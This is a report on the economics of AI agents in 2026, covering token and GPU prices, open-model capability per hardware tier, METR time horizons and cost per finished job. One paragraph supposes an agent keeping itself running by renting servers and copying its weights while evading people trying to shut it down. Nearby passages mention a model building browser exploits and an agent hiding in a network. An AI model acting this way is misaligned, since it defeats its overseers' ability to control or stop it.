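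If a job needs only the capability of last year's best model, the agent can do it more cheaply each year. But an agent that has to compete with people who use the newest models may have to keep buying the newest models too, and their prices have been rising.

EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price customers paid per token fell by 39% from October to November 2026. Total spending still rose by 8% because usage grew so much. This average can fall even if no provider cuts its prices, if customers switch to cheaper models.

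In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) attributes the fall in token prices over the year to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the corporate card company Ramp, told Phillips that the businesses using AI most heavily were slowing their spending the fastest, and that a fairly cheap model was enough for much of their work.

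### Demand is growing faster than supply

Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce if all of them ran K2.6. These 3.4 million GPUs made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch calculated how long the chips would take to do the arithmetic and move the data, then adjusted the result to match 111 real tests.

The cost of tokens depends heavily on the length of the input. The last column of the table below shows what the tokens would cost if each GPU rented for $10 an hour, close to the market price in late November.

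| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Output of all 3.4 million GPUs | Cost per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion per second | $0.47 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion per second | $1.57 |
| 128,000 | 500 million per second | $19 |

Each output token costs 40 times as much with the longest prompts as with the shortest. The calculation treats every request as new, so an agent that reuses its cache would pay less. Even so, a cost per million tokens means little unless the prompt length is also given.

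Epoch AI expected this supply to grow 3.4-fold a year, through more chips and better ones. Demand appeared to be growing about tenfold, based on the number of tokens Google processes and on an estimate for all providers. Epoch AI also estimated that if everyone who programs with AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. With the longest prompts, the chips in the estimate could supply only 500 million.

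The supply estimate is firmer than the demand estimate. Token counts combine small and large models, and falling token prices caused some of the growth. Demand for a large model at a fixed price may therefore have grown much less than tenfold. The estimate appeared in a series that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as informal analysis by individual authors.

Computing capacity for agent workloads has since grown faster than the May forecast. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that it had grown 4.6-fold in a year, partly because newer chips have more and faster memory. That is still less than half the estimated growth in demand.

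If demand exceeds supply, the price of running large models should rise, and people with simpler needs should move to smaller ones. That fits what happened for most of 2026, when the newest models became more expensive even though the average price per token fell.

### GPU rents rose in 2026, then began to slip

In theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, the head of a company that tracks GPU prices says that rents for all major types fell in 2025 but have risen 15% to 20% since January 2026. These figures are for specialised GPU clouds without long contracts. At the end of November, Phillips also found that rents had risen over the year while token prices fell. Even the A100, which dates from 2020, became more expensive to rent, so operators couldn't avoid the increase by choosing older chips.

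By late November, some rents were falling again. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX, which rents out computing from its own data centres, cut its price for Nvidia's Blackwell chips (including the B200 and B300) from $15.50 to about $11 an hour. Anthropic had handed back some of the chips it was renting. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, also in The Information, cites brokers who think some AI companies rented more than they could use.

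On 3 December, 24 of the 82 offers in *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index* were at least 20% below their usual price over the previous 90 days. In the last week of November, the B300 became 5.7% cheaper to rent, while rents rose 4.7% for the B200 and also increased for the H100 and H200.

For most of 2026, an agent that rented its own GPUs faced rising costs, while one that bought tokens often paid less. API prices may not stay this low. According to Phillips, the industry charges less than it spends, and the gap is growing. If providers raise prices to cover their costs, running an open model on rented hardware will become more competitive, especially if rents keep falling.

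## How capable the models are that fit on each kind of hardware

A home computer makes an agent independent of large providers only if it can run a model good enough for the job. In late 2026, the best open model that fits on one gaming graphics card is well behind the best open model of any size, which is well behind the best closed models. But models of a given size are improving quickly.

### The best open models for each machine

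Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, publishes two overall scores. The Progress Index estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models given different tests. The Intelligence Index combines nine current tests, five of which are agent tasks, such as changing open-source software or using online business tools.

The table below gives Progress Index scores from November and early December 2026, taken from Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)* and *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*. The machine listed for each model is an estimate that assumes about 4.25 bits per weight and a modest context.

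| Smallest suitable machine | Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Progress Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gaming card | Qwen4 35B A3B (Alibaba) | 35 billion | 3 billion | 300 |
| One gaming card | Inkling 2 Mini (Thinking Machines) | 26 billion | 5.4 billion | 300 |
| Desktop with 128 GB | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (Alibaba) | 180 billion | 6 billion | 320 |
| Desktop with 512 GB | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 324 |
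| Desktop with 512 GB | Hy4 (Tencent) | 774 billion | 50 billion | 327 |
| One server with eight B300s, or two with older GPUs | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 341 |

Moving from a gaming card to a 128 GB desktop raises the score by 20 points, while quadrupling the desktop's memory adds only seven more. Model size alone doesn't explain the scores. Artificial Analysis' *中型开放权重 AI 模型比较(40B-150B)* covers models between the gaming-card and server classes. The best has 124 billion parameters and scores 307, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL has 120 billion and scores 282, less than the best gaming-card models.

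An older server may not run a better model than a large desktop can. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory and a large Mac Studio has 512 GB, but no leading open model that needs the extra memory scores higher than Hy4, which fits on both. The server's advantage is speed. The Mac Studio's memory bandwidth of 800 GB per second limits it to at most about 30 tokens per second with Hy4. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores only three points lower and could reach about 90 on the same machine, because it uses far fewer weights per token.

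Several B300 servers can run more agents than one can, but they can't run a better open model, because the best one, K3.1 Pro, already fits on a single server.

Compressed models may do slightly worse than these scores suggest. Artificial Analysis generally tests models through providers' APIs, so its scores don't reflect losses from any extra quantization a home user needs. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B takes up 28.8 GiB even at 8 bits. A 32 GB card can hold that version but has little room left for an agent's context.

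### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers measure the gap between open and closed models either in time or in points. The time gap is how long ago a closed model first did as well as today's best open model. The gap in points is how many points higher the best closed model scores now.

Epoch AI rates open and closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. From January to May 2026, the best open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the gap at three months and about 7 points.

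Kimi K2.6 shows how the two measures work. It scored 151.6 when Moonshot AI released it in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so K2.6 was about five months behind. It was also 6 points behind the best closed model at the time, GPT-5.4 Pro, and almost 8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, which followed three days later. These scores are uncertain, and Epoch AI's range for K2.6, 148 to 159, is wider than the average gap.

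An open model can be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable than the best of them, if closed models have just improved a lot. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) calculated the time gap from Artificial Analysis' scores. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60, so GLM-5.2 was 9 points behind the best closed model.

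In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue that the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles. A closed developer finds a new approach and pulls ahead, then open developers work out how to copy it. The paper divides the history of language models into three periods and uses different benchmarks for each. The second period began with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview in September 2024, and open models took 8.5 months to catch up with it. In the third, the period of agents, K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time has halved with each period.

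That trend measures the time to match the first closed model of a period, not the best one available when the open model arrives. It also counts from release dates, but developers may finish a model months before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues point out that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. The best model inside a closed company can therefore be further ahead of open models than a comparison of public releases shows.

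Later results on specific skills mostly show gaps longer than the four-month average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in September 2026 at about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, and in October at six to seven months for cybersecurity. Chinese developers make most of the leading open models, and from 2023 until the end of 2025, Chinese models of all kinds trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI.

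### Kimi K3 at release and now

Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models when Moonshot AI announced it on 16 July 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) placed it third on the Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released less than three months earlier. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* records that the weights became public on 26 July.

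The second column of scores below comes from GDPval-AA, a set of realistic office tasks. The scores are Elo ratings, as used in chess, and depend on how often a model's work beats that of other models.

| Model | Weights | Intelligence Index, mid-2026 | GDPval-AA rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 60 | 1,760 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 57 | 1,668 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 51 | 1,514 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 44 | 1,190 |

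Fable 5's 92-point lead over K3 means it would win about 63% of comparisons between the two, by the usual Elo formula. K3 would beat K2.6, its predecessor from three months earlier, about 94% of the time. K3 also came first on a test of automating business software, with a score of 53%, and second to Fable 5 on long office projects.

K3 answered 46% of difficult knowledge questions correctly, up from 33% for K2.6. But when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining 51% of the time, up from 39% for K2.6.

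By November 2026, the best closed models had moved well ahead of the best open ones. K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, was the best open model and scored 46 in Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*. Artificial Analysis' page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gave Anthropic's newest public model a score of 65, the highest of any closed model and 19 points above K3.1 Pro. The next best open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored only 33. K3.1 Pro scored lower than K3's 57 because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests, not because it is a worse model, and only scores from the same version of the index are comparable.

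Scores also depend on how much a model reasons before it answers. At its low-effort setting, K3 scores just 17 on the index, according to Artificial Analysis. An operator who limits reasoning to save time or money may get much weaker results from a large model than its top score suggests.

### How far models for one gaming card trail

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on a single high-end gaming card matched the best closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It compared them on graduate-level science questions, a broad multiple-choice exam, the Intelligence Index and users' votes on rival answers. LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on the science questions in July 2025, close to the 75% OpenAI's o1 had scored seven months earlier.

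Small models continued to improve in 2026. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B a score of 42, the same as GPT-5 at its medium setting. OpenAI had released GPT-5 eight months earlier, and by April the best closed models scored 57.

Epoch AI's index gives a similar picture for Qwen3.5 35B, which was released in February 2026 and scored 144.9. This put it more than ten months behind the frontier, as OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 in April 2025. A comparison with Claude Opus 4.1, which was released in August 2025 and scored 144.7, suggests a gap of less than seven months, but Opus 4.1 was not the best closed model of its time on this index. The margins of error for all three scores overlap, so the true gap with the frontier could be shorter.

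The newest small models are much better still. On the Progress Index, Qwen3.6 35B, from April 2026, scores 260, and Qwen4 35B scores 300. That 40-point gain in less than eight months is almost as large as the current gap between Qwen4 and K3.1 Pro. The larger models will improve too, so gaming-card models won't necessarily catch up in another eight months.

The gap is still wide on the harder tests in the current Intelligence Index, where Qwen3.8 27B and Inkling 2 Mini both score 20, less than a third of Fable 5.2's 65. In April, Qwen3.5 scored almost three-quarters as high as the best closed model, but the tests have changed since then, which explains at least some of the drop in relative score. There is no reliable late-2026 estimate of the gap in months to compare with Epoch AI's 6 to 12.

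### Why the two gaps can move apart

The gap between open and closed models can shrink without helping people with a gaming card. Before K3, the best open model was 9 points behind Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index. K3 cut the gap to 3 points, but it has almost four times as many parameters as GLM-5.2, so people who can run GLM-5.2 at home can't necessarily run K3.

Leading open models have grown much larger. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that K3 and DeepSeek's R1 both performed close to the best closed models of their time, but that K3, released 18 months after R1, is about four times as large. According to Moonshot AI's Kimi announcement, the company's models had been the largest open models for nine of the previous twelve months.

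In November 2025, an enthusiast could still run one of the strongest open models on two desktops. Willison (2025) reports that Kimi K2 Thinking generated 15 tokens per second on two Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each, with no further quantization. K3's file is more than twice as large, so the model needs four such machines.

The gap for home users can also shrink while the gap between open and closed models stays the same. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 180 billion parameters and scores 320 on the Progress Index, slightly higher than the company's 2.4-trillion-parameter model at 318. About the same measured ability now fits on a desktop instead of a large server, though the smaller model didn't bring open models any closer to the frontier.

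### Whether small models' scores carry over to real work

Developers can raise a model's score by training it on exercises that resemble a benchmark. Epoch AI warns that this is more likely with small open models, so they may lag further behind in real use than benchmarks suggest. Cloutier and colleagues have the same concern about models of any size. K3 beats Fable 5 on their combined score, but they prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because public tests are easy to train for and partly because Anthropic's software around the model is better.

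Some developers report larger leads for their models than independent tests show. Alibaba reported that Qwen3.6-35B scored 73.4 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, against 52.0 for Google's Gemma 4 31B, according to The Decoder. On Artificial Analysis' broader Progress Index, Qwen leads by only 7 points, 260 to 253.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the developers of a 375-billion-parameter open model, places the model close to GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 on one test of tool use. On the Intelligence Index, the model scores 18, two points below Qwen3.8 27B, which is a fourteenth of its size. Both results can be true, because a model can be good at one kind of tool use and poor at the wider range of tasks in the index.

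Factual knowledge is a clear weakness of small models. One of Artificial Analysis' tests adds points for right answers and subtracts them for wrong ones, so a score of zero means equal numbers of each. Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5's overall score but got −42 on this test, compared with −10 for GPT-5. A 397-billion-parameter model from the same family got −30. However, Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.5 27B beat GPT-5 on agent tasks, 55 to 46.

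*JFinBench* (2026), which uses questions from Japanese financial certification exams, also links knowledge to model size. Among nine open models tested without tools, larger ones usually scored higher, with a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Training also affected scores. K3.1 Pro beat K3 by 3.5 points at the same size, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat several models with about twice as many parameters. An agent with internet access can look up many facts, but it has to identify when a lookup is needed.

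Small models can complete some long tasks, such as the software jobs that Qwen3.8-27B solved in Kim's DeepSWE tests. These jobs have a definite goal and automatic checks, so the model can often verify its work.

Running a simulated business is harder, because one poor decision can affect many later ones. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine business for a simulated year. Qwen3.5 35B finished with $463, even though it was about level with Claude Opus 4.1 on a general index. The best model listed in Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* finished with $16,843. The Qwen model dates from February 2026, and newer models that fit on a gaming card may do better.

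Even large open models lag further behind closed ones on long tasks than on short ones, at least in cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, which came out seven months before it. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for earlier open models, so open models were catching up, but an average score on short tests would still have overstated how well GLM-5.2 could run a long operation.

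### Fixed abilities and the moving frontier

Over time, smaller models usually match the ability of earlier, larger ones. In July 2026, the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling Small, which has 276 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) reports that it scored within one point of Inkling, the 975-billion-parameter model the company had released two weeks earlier.

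Over a longer period the change is larger. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open model from August 2025 with 117 billion parameters, scores 240 on the Progress Index. K2 Horizon 7B, with only 7 billion, now scores 256. At 4 bits, its weights would take up less than 4 GB, so it could run on an ordinary laptop. A large gaming computer is therefore no longer necessary for that overall score, though the smaller model may contain less factual knowledge or do worse on tasks outside the index.

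This matters most for harms that require a fixed level of ability. Software developers sometimes publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to find the weakness. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. An attacker who can do this before the update arrives does not need the best model. Anyone who has downloaded GLM-5.3 keeps that ability, and smaller models may later do the same work more cheaply.

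Defenders can still make an old ability less useful. If Firefox users received updates sooner, an attacker would have less time to build and use an attack. The same model might then be too slow to succeed.

Other harms depend on being better than an opponent. An agent that tries to hide inside a company's network, for example, may face defenders with newer closed models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. If both sides improve at the same rate, the agent may be no more likely to avoid detection, even though it is more capable.

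An agent trying to keep itself running would need both kinds of ability. Renting a server, copying a weights file and restarting a program are fairly fixed tasks, which small models should do more reliably as they improve. Success at evading people trying to find it and shut it down depends on the tools those people have at the time.

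## What an agent spends to finish a job

Cheap tokens don't save money if the agent needs many more of them, or if it fails and has to start again. What counts for whoever pays is the cost of a finished job:

*cost per success = steps per attempt × cost per step × expected number of attempts*

A step is one call to the model and the action that follows it. If a share *P* of attempts succeeds, the agent makes 1 ÷ *P* attempts per success on average. An agent that takes 100 steps at 5 cents each and succeeds a quarter of the time spends $5 per attempt and $20 per finished job.

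On a rented machine, an attempt costs the hourly rent times the hours it takes, including time spent waiting for tools. Kim's 3-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B solved 47 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks, which take an agent about 50 minutes each on average. At the lowest rental offer for an RTX 5090, 113 attempts of that length would cost about $13, or 28 cents per solved task. Even if the card took five times as long, each solved task would cost less than $1.50. A 50-minute attempt with Kimi K3 on a B300 server, rented at the late-November market price, would cost $72, or $9 if eight sessions shared the server. K3 would probably solve more of the tasks, but not enough to make up that difference, so it is worth renting only for jobs that the smaller model can't finish.

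### How METR measures what agents can finish

Agents succeed less often as jobs get longer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, expresses this as a 50% time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for a task that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs each agent six times on every task, then fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the predicted success rate is 50%. It describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

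*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in METR's figures for November 2026, the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. These are frontier models, most of which are closed. If the best open models trail by four to seven months, the same trend would put their horizons at roughly 7 to 12 hours.

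Horizons this long are hard to measure. METR (2026) reported in March that its earlier set had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that the margin of error was often a factor of two in either direction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

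METR's tasks also have clearer instructions than most paid work, and results that software can mark. Models do worse when a task calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

Records from inside AI companies suggest much shorter horizons for everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. An extrapolation from METR's results gives 26.7 hours for September 2026, while OpenAI's internal data imply about 12 minutes and Google's about 9. Part of this gap may come from the extrapolation, which relies on models' scores on a different index. For longer tasks, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026)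 found that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, as reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). That would put the 50% horizon for OpenAI's own research at around three hours, a ninth of METR's figure.

### Ord's estimate of an agent's hourly cost

If each increase in the horizon takes much more computing than the last, the best agents could become too expensive to use. The philosopher Toby Ord examined whether this was happening in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of doing a task at its 50% horizon, divided by the hours a person would need. The hourly cost stays the same if the horizon and the cost of such a task both triple, but if the cost grows faster than the horizon, agents become more expensive relative to people.

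METR's total spending couldn't answer the question, because METR often keeps paying for computing long after a model has stopped improving. Ord instead used a METR chart that shows how the horizon grows as an agent's budget rises. For a human engineer, the chart shows a nearly straight line at about $120 an hour. Each agent's curve rises steeply and then flattens. Ord marked two points on it:

- The sweet spot is where the agent gets the most horizon per dollar.
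- The saturation point is where a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

Agents cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3) at the task lengths where they are most cost-effective. They cost far more near the limit of what they can do. Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour at the point where more spending brought little improvement. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same as the engineer. At its full time horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour and failed half the time.

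Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both points. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs at the frontier are rising exponentially. If so, agents would first reach a given horizon at an impractical price and become affordable only later. But the chart covered few models. METR had also estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from the price of o1, an older, expensive model, so Ord warned that the true costs might be several times lower.

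### The case that relative costs are not rising

A later reply to Ord used METR's records of individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. For each model, it took completed tasks close to the model's horizon and divided the cost of the tokens by what a person would have charged. The ratio was typically about 3% for current frontier models, and it had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Longer completed tasks also did not cost more, relative to human pay, than shorter ones.

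The author then calculated how long the horizon would be if a company capped its spending at a fixed share of the human cost. With caps from 1/4 to 1/32, the horizon still doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, barely slower than with no cap.

According to the reply, Ord's figures are too high because they divide an agent's budget, the most it may spend on any one task, by a horizon that doesn't match it. Raising the budget lengthens the measured horizon partly because the agent can then finish tasks much longer than the horizon. This is like dividing the price of a four-hour task by 1.6 hours. GPT-5 spent a median of $1.29 on the one-to-two-hour tasks it completed, but it needed a budget of more than $10 per task for its horizon to reach that range.

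High spending on agents doesn't settle the dispute either. Udinmwen reports that top researchers at OpenAI spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. That would pay Ord's engineer for about 190 hours, but the agents may have done more than 190 hours of work. To settle the dispute, we would need the cost and outcome of every run, including failures, for successive models using the same agent software and actual prices.

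The reply comes closer to this than Ord's analysis does because it uses individual runs and covers more models, so the evidence for a rising hourly cost now looks weak. But METR's records don't separate input tokens from output tokens, so the reply assumes equal numbers of each, which roughly matched the few tasks with exact costs. The agents also ran on different software, and both analyses predate the 27-hour figure.

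The 3% covers only successful runs, so it understates the cost of a finished job. At its 50% horizon, an agent fails once for each success on average. If the operator stopped every failed run once it had cost a quarter of the human price, a success would cost at most about 3% + 25% = 28% of what a person charges. That is still cheap, but most of the money would be spent on failed runs.

### How reliability falls on longer jobs

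To estimate the number of attempts for a job of any length, one needs a formula for the chance of success. The simplest assumes that the agent is equally likely to fail in every hour's worth of work. For a job of length *t* and a 50% horizon of *T*, both in human hours:

*P = 0.5^(t/T)*

This is the formula for radioactive decay. A job twice as long as the horizon succeeds 25% of the time, and one three times as long 12.5%. Ord proposed it in 2025 as a fit to METR's data. Gus Hamilton then showed that a model in which the risk of failure declines during the job may fit equally well:

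*P = exp(−ln 2 × (t/T)^κ)*

When κ (kappa) is 1, this formula is the same as the first. When κ is below 1, an agent that gets through the early part of a job becomes less likely to fail later. Hamilton estimates κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people, who learn more about a task as they go. Both formulas give a 50% chance of success at the horizon, but they differ greatly for much longer jobs, where there are few measurements. Ord has since said that Hamilton is probably right.

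If a job would take a person 40 hours and the agent has a five-hour horizon, *t/T* is 8. The constant-risk formula then gives a success probability of 0.5⁸, or 0.4%. With κ = 0.7, the probability is exp(−ln 2 × 8^0.7) = exp(−2.97), or about 5%. With the same κ and a 27-hour horizon, *t/T* is 1.48 and the probability is 40%.

An early-2026 analysis of agents' costs assumed that an agent takes 80 steps, at 22 cents each, to do an hour of human work. A job that takes a person 40 hours would then take an agent 3,200 steps and cost $704 per attempt, compared with $6,000 for a person paid $150 an hour.

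| Horizon | Risk of failure | Chance of success | Expected attempts | Computing cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | Constant | 0.4% | 256 | $180,000 |
| 5 hours | Declining (κ = 0.7) | 5% | 19.5 | $13,700 |
| 27 hours | Constant | 36% | 2.8 | $2,000 |
| 27 hours | Declining (κ = 0.7) | 40% | 2.5 | $1,750 |

The choice of formula changes the cost thirteenfold when the horizon is five hours, but it hardly matters at 27 hours because the job is then not much longer than the horizon.

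The horizon itself matters more. If the estimate were off by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 in either direction, the horizon would be between 12 and 62 hours, and the chance of success with κ = 0.7 would be between 19% and 60%. An open model with a horizon of 7 to 12 hours would succeed 10% to 20% of the time. If the job were as messy as OpenAI's internal research and the horizon were only three hours, the chance would be 1.4%, and a success would take about 70 attempts on average.

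Neither formula fits short tasks well. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed data on 228 of METR's tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

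### When a longer horizon saves more than cheaper tokens

With κ = 0.7, lengthening the horizon from five to 27 hours cuts the cost of the 40-hour job by a factor of almost eight. For lower prices to save as much, the cost of a step would have to fall from 22 cents to less than 3. A longer horizon can remove most of the attempts because the horizon is part of the exponent, while halving the price of tokens only halves the bill.

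A more reliable model can therefore be cheaper overall even if its tokens cost more. For this job, the model with the 27-hour horizon would remain the cheaper choice until its steps cost nearly eight times as much as the other model's. The price of output tokens only tripled from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

For short jobs, token prices matter more than reliability. On a one-hour job, the longer horizon raises the chance of success from 80% to 93%, which cuts the expected attempts from 1.25 to 1.07 and saves about 14%. Halving the token price would save 50%. When a job is shorter than the horizon, the agent succeeds more than half the time, so even perfect reliability would cut the computing cost by less than half. A small, cheap model can be good enough for an agent that takes only short jobs, but week-long jobs require the most reliable model available.

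### Why a second attempt may not help

Dividing by *P* gives the right average when an agent tries many different jobs once each. It can greatly underestimate the cost of retrying one particular job, because the agent may fail for the same reason every time. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

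Suppose an agent gets three jobs: one it always completes, one it completes half the time, and one it can never complete. The first round takes three attempts and produces 1.5 successes on average, or two attempts per success. The second round repeats only the failures, which always include the impossible job and half the time include the job with even odds. That round averages 1.5 attempts and 0.25 successes, or six attempts per extra success, which is three times the simple estimate of two.

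An agent needs a rule for giving up, because retrying won't help with a job its model can't do. It might do better to switch to another model, which may fail on different jobs. An agent that runs its own weights can switch only if it has a second model and enough memory to load it.

### The cost of checking

Checking whether an attempt succeeded also costs money. The early-2026 analysis assumed that a person paid $150 an hour would review each attempt, taking 20% of the time a person would need to do the job. For the 40-hour job, that is eight hours and $1,200 per attempt, on top of $704 for computing, so checking makes up 63% of the total. If computing costs only 3% of human pay, as the reply to Ord found for successful runs, checking costs almost seven times as much as computing.

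With a 27-hour horizon and κ = 0.7, the job would cost about $4,740 per success, compared with $6,000 for a person. Even if computing were free, it would still cost about $3,000. With a five-hour horizon, checking alone would cost $23,400, because the reviewer would have to read almost 20 attempts to find a good one. The reviewer costs less than a person doing the work only if the horizon is at least 12 hours for this job, so below that, no fall in token prices would make the agent worth using.

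Checking an agent's work costs much less when software can do it. A computer can verify a formal proof, and a programmer can run a set of tests in seconds, which helps explain why coding agents were an early commercial success. But tests miss some faults. METR found that agents' success rates fell substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

Dividing a job into parts also helps, if someone checks each part. With a 27-hour horizon, each of eight five-hour parts would succeed about 81% of the time, and the whole job would cost about $2,360, half as much as before. But if nobody checked until the end, all eight parts would be right only 18% of the time, compared with 40% for a single long attempt. This is because, under the declining-risk formula, failure is most likely at the start, and every new part begins there again. Many long jobs also don't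 divide cleanly. METR chooses long tasks that people can't easily split, such as debugging a system in which every fix reveals a new problem.

The analysis assumed a five-hour horizon in February 2026 that would double every seven months, reaching ten hours in September 2026 and 27 hours around July 2027. METR's measurements already suggested faster growth. In January, METR (2026) had estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. By early March, Cotra (2026) had reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 27-hour figure came about eight months earlier than forecast, but METR had added harder tasks by then, so the comparison is not exact.

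The forecast was that AI agents would become cheaper than human workers for week-long jobs during 2027, with the cost of checking included. Under its cost assumptions, a 27-hour time horizon is already enough for that, at least for jobs as well specified as METR's tasks.

### Work that no human checks

An agent can have another model review its work, but the two may make the same mistakes. The early-2026 analysis considered a reviewer that would catch 90% of failures if its errors were unrelated to the agent's, but only 45% if their errors overlapped moderately. On the 40-hour job with a 27-hour horizon, 40% of the accepted work would be good with no review, 55% with the overlapping reviewer and 87% with the independent one. These figures assume that the reviewer never rejects good work.

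A customer who receives bad work may refuse to pay or go elsewhere. The analysis simulated two companies that sold agents' work, each doing ten jobs a month per client. The company that skipped human checks made more money at first but lost clients faster. If 10% of clients left after a month with bad work, the company that checked had earned more in total after about 15 months. If half left, this took about five months. The departure rates are invented to illustrate the effect, and clients who buy only once a year would react much more slowly.

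An agent that fails can also do damage that a retry doesn't undo, and a reviewer of the finished work may miss the damage if the work looks fine.

Cheap computing gives companies a reason to supervise less. At 5 cents a step, a ten-hour job costs $40 in computing per attempt, while a two-hour human review costs $300. A company that can tolerate some failures may save money by letting the agent work unsupervised, testing the result automatically and retrying if it fails.

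## What an agent could earn, and whether that covers its costs

Qu and colleagues write the break-even condition for an agent that has to support itself as:

*expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + hosting + transaction fees + retries*

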